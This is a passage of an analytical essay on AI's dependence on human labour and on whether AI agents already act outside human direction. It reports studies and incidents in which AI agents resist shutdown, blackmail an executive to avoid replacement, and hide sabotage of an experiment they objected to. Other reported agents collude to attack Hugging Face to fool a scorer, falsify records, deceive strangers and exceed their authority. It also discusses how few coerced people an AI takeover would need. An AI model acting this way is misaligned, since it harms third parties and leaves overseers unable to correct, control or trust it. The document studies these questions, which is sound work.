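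The work that remains is also spread across the world. Suppose machines take over 99 per cent of the work in 100 million jobs. The rest would equal a million full-time jobs, but one person can't work in a mine in Chile in the morning and on a telephone pole in Ohio in the afternoon. If 20 million places each need a person on hand, AI would still need 20 million people, each busy about 5 per cent of the time.

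Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would take over the odd jobs as a group. Programmers once had to automate arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time, because their training covered all of these. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern. If it does, the last one per cent could disappear quite suddenly, after years in which people seemed indispensable.

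Lee and Cotra both want to see how the number and quality of humanoid robots change, and Lee particularly wants to know what the robots cost and how easily people can repair them. If specialised robots spread quickly while humanoids stayed rare, Lee would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count any automation that took over more of the chain, whatever the robots' shape.

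### Why the number of people matters

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI, and Lee agrees. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain, starting with how automated TSMC's plants are, and then track how many people could die without affecting the AIs.

The fewer people an AI needed, the easier it would be for it to take control without being self-sufficient. An AI that needed 10 million people would have to persuade or coerce about one person in 800, while one that needed 1,000 would have to persuade or coerce only about one in 8 million. Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few willing defectors or people acting under threat become a serious concern.

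It also matters whether those people need special skills. A thousand chip engineers could halt production by refusing to work. But Cotra also considers a world in which an AI has all the expertise and people wear cameras and earpieces so that it can tell them what to do. If one of them refused, almost anyone could take their place.

Lee thinks such a society would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, though it would need tens of millions of people rather than a thousand. He hopes they wouldn't put up with it. The AI in this scenario depends completely on people, but no individual has much bargaining power unless they refuse together. The arrangement resembles the semi-automatic systems of Licklider's day, in which the operators were there mainly to help the machine.

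### Research at AI companies

AI does a much larger share of the work in AI research than in mining or power-station repair, at least by the AI companies' own account. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. In September, the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

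The agents need a good deal of supervision. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded. The figure also doesn't distinguish small hints from major help, so it doesn't show how many of these tasks the agents would have failed on their own.

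People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. This is partly because agents are limited in what they can do, and high-level planning accounts for very little of what they write. But a company can also reserve decisions for people even when a machine could make them well. The fact that people choose the goals is therefore better evidence that they have authority over the machines than that the machines are unable to choose.

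Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives similar figures about itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of its research and development AI carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It didn't reach level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

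A newer figure comes from a stock-market filing by Anthropic. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work, so it would be wrong to conclude that the company needs people for only a tenth of its programming. Its workforce also grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, but its sales grew far faster, so it may have hired because it had more work to do.

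Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that, in an internal Anthropic study from October 2026, agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring.

Some of that waiting may only mean that employees left a session open while they were away. But if an agent does wait for 80 per cent of the time, one that never had to wait could do up to five times as much work in the same time. The figure is therefore evidence both that agents depend on people and that companies have a strong reason to end that dependence.

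The more work agents take over, the more the remaining human work limits the pace. If agents learn to do nine hours of a ten-hour project instantly, the project takes one hour instead of ten, all of it human work. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. This could make people look increasingly essential right up until machines learn to do those tasks too, much as wages in Korinek and Suh's model stay high until the last task is automated.

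### Two papers that agents could not write

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains much worse at choosing goals. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something close to this from outside the company. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model usage, additional computing credit and web access. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would any other submission.

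The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed ideas much like those of the human authors, but they tested them on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

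The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and their own reviewing process never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. In these cases the AI could often tell that the research was poor but lacked the judgement to do something about it.

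Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software and found nearly all the same failures, so the problem is less likely to be specific to one model. They plan further tests with newer models.

The result doesn't prove that AI research would stop without people. Kirgis and colleagues also list experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving a single measurable score, such as how fast a small language model trains. Agents working alone might make slow progress of that kind even if they never wrote a good paper, and Cotra's threshold of adequacy requires only slow progress.

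### When people stop checking

Outside the AI companies, people's role in programming is moving from writing code to checking it, and they can't keep up with the checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting them.

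The company came close to its target after ten months. By then AI was writing about 90 per cent of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
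| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

The company thus kept up partly by having AI check changes and partly by having people approve them without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Perhaps much of the human review had never been necessary. But the study's measures would miss faults that take a long time to appear and code that will be hard to maintain.

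Anthropic faces the same shortage of human attention. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the company's October study, says that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in sessions with employees could take more than half the working week. Anthropic also monitors its agents automatically. According to Mint, one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

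A fall in human checking could mean that machines have learned to catch their own mistakes and depend less on people, or that people are still needed but no longer have time to check. A company's figures would look the same in either case until something went wrong.

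## Whether AI systems already act outside human direction

In several incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations' computers and tried to deceive strangers, though nobody had asked them to. Researchers had already spent more than a year testing whether AI models resist being shut down or replaced. The incidents and the tests can both look like proof that machines already want to be free of people.

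An AI system shows a preference for independence if it avoids human direction in many different settings, even when doing so hurts its performance on its assigned task, and unclear instructions don't explain the behavior. A system that ignores an instruction because it is pursuing its assigned task doesn't meet this standard, just as a dog that ignores a whistle because it is chasing the stick its owner threw isn't trying to run away.

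Harm to the task matters because any task gives a machine a reason to remove whatever is in the way. This makes the test strict, and a system that fails it could still be dangerous. A machine that wanted freedom only to finish its work would fail, and so might one that hid its aims well.

### Shutting a model down in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

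The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models resisted. When the researchers told them to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when they added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, but fell to 2 per cent when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

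A team at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025, *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*).

| What the researchers told Gemini | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, so keep requesting problems | 100% |
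| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model, and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure overstates Gemini's resistance, because the researchers counted any response other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply. Gemini often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, though it sometimes tried to disable the shutdown. With the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. They could still fail occasionally, since even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

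The last row is probably the best evidence against a wish to survive. A model that valued running for its own sake would have had just as much reason to resist shutdown after finishing the maths, but none did. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to complete their task and didn't know which instruction took priority.

Gemini may also have treated the shutdown as part of a game. In a third of the runs in which it had no advance warning and failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. There were far fewer failures after a warning, but it raised this possibility in 89 per cent of them. In the discussion below the study, one of the researchers compares the test to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might reasonably assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key anyway.

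A reader objected that the warning was already clear. If a teacher tells students to let anyone who asks take their pens during a quiz, the students don't hide them. The experiment can't fully settle this, because the researchers both told Gemini that shutdown came first and explained what it had to do to comply. The rise from 84 to 100 per cent could be due to either change.

Thorstad adds that Palisade's study involved a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that the problem was largely with Grok 4. The point about Grok 4 is true only of the results after the researchers told the models to comply. Before that, models from two companies resisted about nine times in ten.

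These results don't show a preference for independence. Avoiding shutdown helped the models with their assigned task, and sufficiently clear instructions stopped or nearly stopped the behavior.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes tests of a harsher conflict. Sixteen models from several developers each managed the email of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that day. In the main version, the researchers had also told the model to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning.

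In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 did so 80 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 15 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick never did until the researchers slightly changed its instructions. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models, but no model misbehaved when both were absent.

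In one variation, the replacement had the same goals and would do the job better. Most models still used blackmail, which is hard to explain as an attempt to finish an assigned task. Anthropic suspects a desire to survive, bad reasoning about what was good for the company, and distrust of the set-up all played a part. Unclear instructions can't fully explain the behavior either, because models often disobeyed direct orders not to do such things.

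Role-play might explain more. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed the only option. Colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, the board could not be reached, and his likely successors agreed with him. A model trained on many stories might predict that this one leads to blackmail.

However, Anthropic found that when it asked Claude to decide whether it was in a test, Claude misbehaved more in the runs where it wrote that the situation was real. If Claude had blackmailed people only because it thought it was playing a part, we would expect more misbehaviour in the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. But a model's written account of its situation may not reflect what determined its behaviour.

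Even if the models did want to survive, blackmailing someone to keep a job isn't a bid for independence, because a model that succeeded would go on managing the same company's email. Anthropic also lists restrictions on a model's autonomy among the threats that could produce harmful behaviour. Harmful behaviour in response to such restrictions is closer to a preference for independence, but the evidence for it comes from the same kind of staged office scenario.

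Newer models do better on these tests. Claw Times reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored perfectly on them. Training can evidently change the behaviour, though a perfect score on a well-known test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

### Sabotage in simulated jobs

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for unfamiliar situations. In one simulation, an AI agent worked on a research project that was about to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent had objected, but the project's leader had overruled it.

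Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. With so few runs, its true rate of hidden sabotage could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The other 11 models hid sabotage once in 220 runs, but many of them interfered openly, in up to 13 of 20 runs.

This comes closer to passing the test than the shutdown experiments do. The instructions were clear, and Gemini deliberately spoiled its assigned work. It also pursued a goal that the people in charge had rejected, which is independence of aims. But that goal was to stop one experiment, and Gemini showed no sign of aiming to escape human direction altogether.

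Gemini may also have been playing the character suggested by the simulation's record of its earlier objections. In 12 of the 20 runs, it remarked that the situation might be a test. It hid its sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much with so few runs. Lynch and colleagues found similar sabotage by Gemini in other simulated jobs, but they were searching for misbehaviour and used Gemini itself to adjust the research scenario. Their rates therefore don't show how often such sabotage would happen in ordinary work.

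Disobedience can also come from values that people might approve of. In another simulation, GPT-5.5 discovered that its user was misleading investors about money he had paid himself. In one run it told the company's lawyer, and after the user ordered it to stop, it warned the investors too. It acted outside its user's direction, apparently to protect other people.

### The attack on Hugging Face

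The largest incident happened in the real world, in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

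METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of why they did it. Many of the test's tasks were impossible to complete in the required way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

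The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says OpenAI had earlier given a simpler motive for the agents' break-in, which was to steal solutions. But according to METR, many agents already thought their tasks had no solution, so answers would have been of little use to them.

The agents had been told which method was permitted and that any other would fail. They also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so unclear instructions don't explain the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in.

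Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They took this risk to help one another get passing scores and gained no freedom from people, even though it looks like the sacrifice that the test for independence requires. Recruiters often looked for agents that had little of their budget left. Some volunteers also believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose.

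The agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done. When they explained why, they said they wanted to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but false records would mislead human investigators too.

The attack slowed on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. The agents had also learned little that would help them fool the scorer. They were strikingly independent in how they operated, organising themselves without human instruction, but they still ran on OpenAI's computers and were still trying to pass OpenAI's test.

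The investigators had only six days on site and far more material than they could read. They relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its analysis was often charitable to the agents and may have missed or misdescribed things. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, but the investigators say they note any omission important to their conclusions.

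Cotra, one of the investigators, was more pessimistic in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, where she called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The agents' apparent motives are consistent with her view, since seven hundred agents that break into a company for a better score can do a lot of damage even if they have no other goal.

### Deceiving strangers to solve a puzzle

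Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on someone being alert.

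The agents were trying to complete an exercise AISI had set. Mistakes in the set-up led some to believe that no permitted solution existed, but others overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI had also switched off some of the developers' safety filters, allowed internet access, and not specifically told the agents not to deceive people. An employee wouldn't normally need to be told this, but the lack of an instruction makes the incident weaker evidence of defiance than the Hugging Face attack. AISI also can't be sure when Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real.

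Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls this "genie behavior". The name fits because a genie grants a wish as worded, often by means the wisher would have forbidden.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI has since linked its agents to intrusions elsewhere, including Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum. Agents have therefore exceeded their authority in a range of settings, but in the cases that investigators have described in detail, they did so to complete their tasks.

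### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what its users had authorised and misreported what it had done. The press accounts give no rates, so people outside the company can't tell how often this happened.

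According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was also less likely to stop before a task was complete, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within limits. That improvement may be connected to the model's behavior. An agent that gives up easily is less useful, but one that never gives up may override limits to finish its task. This pattern suggests that the model was trying too hard to do its assigned work rather than trying to escape it.

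Different tests can also give conflicting impressions of the same model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the earlier GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. These findings could both be true if the model behaves better on ordinary tasks but worse on the rare ones where an attack would help.

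Mint also describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI research model, meant to work offline, reached a public chatbot during training. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The model had exceeded its authority, but people could still stop it because they controlled the computers it ran on.

### Telling convergence from training

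In these incidents, agents sought information, access and allies without anyone telling them to. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this behaviour in machines with very different goals. In the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's study, one reader argues that even the shutdown tests fit the thesis, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is already reasoning in the way that worries people. The reader argues that such a model doesn't need a lasting desire to survive, because it can work out in each task that survival would help.

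One of the researchers replies that it matters greatly whether people supply the goal each time or the model carries its own goal from task to task. If people supply it, they can add that shutdown takes priority. The reader doubts that people could list every harmful shortcut in advance. The researcher concedes that a general instruction to obey the user's intent wouldn't have stopped the model from resisting shutdown, because it didn't know what the user intended. So clear instructions may work only in situations that somebody has foreseen.

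The other explanation is that agents do what training has rewarded. Developers reward them for finishing tasks, which may teach them to keep going when they should stop. One detail of the Hugging Face attack fits this explanation particularly well. The agents went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions, but they didn't seem to try to disguise their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could also have read. METR suggests that they may have learned they didn't need to, since OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on that reasoning. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

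Both explanations could be correct. Training might give an agent a strong drive to finish its tasks, and the agent might then work out for itself that stolen passwords would help. The explanations differ most in what they imply about correcting the behaviour. Engadget reports that OpenAI plans to look for the root cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems and reward the correct behaviour. This could largely solve the problem if the model has learned a bad habit, but if it works out the value of extra access for itself, it may stop using one shortcut and find another.

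Researchers could test this by training agents to pursue very different goals with equal persistence, such as reducing a warehouse's electricity bill and compiling a catalogue of moths. They could then offer both agents a kind of access that had never earned a reward in training. If both took it because it would help them achieve their goals, that would favour instrumental convergence. If they sought only things that had earned rewards before, training would be the better explanation.

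Testing whether an agent prefers independence would require a different setup, such as one where it could escape supervision only by giving up a tool it needed for its task. If it did so in one unrelated job after another, despite clear instructions not to, neither persistence nor confusion would explain the choice. Investigators would still need to know whether training had rewarded escaping supervision in some other way. METR couldn't examine how training had produced the behaviour of the Hugging Face agents because its agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that question.
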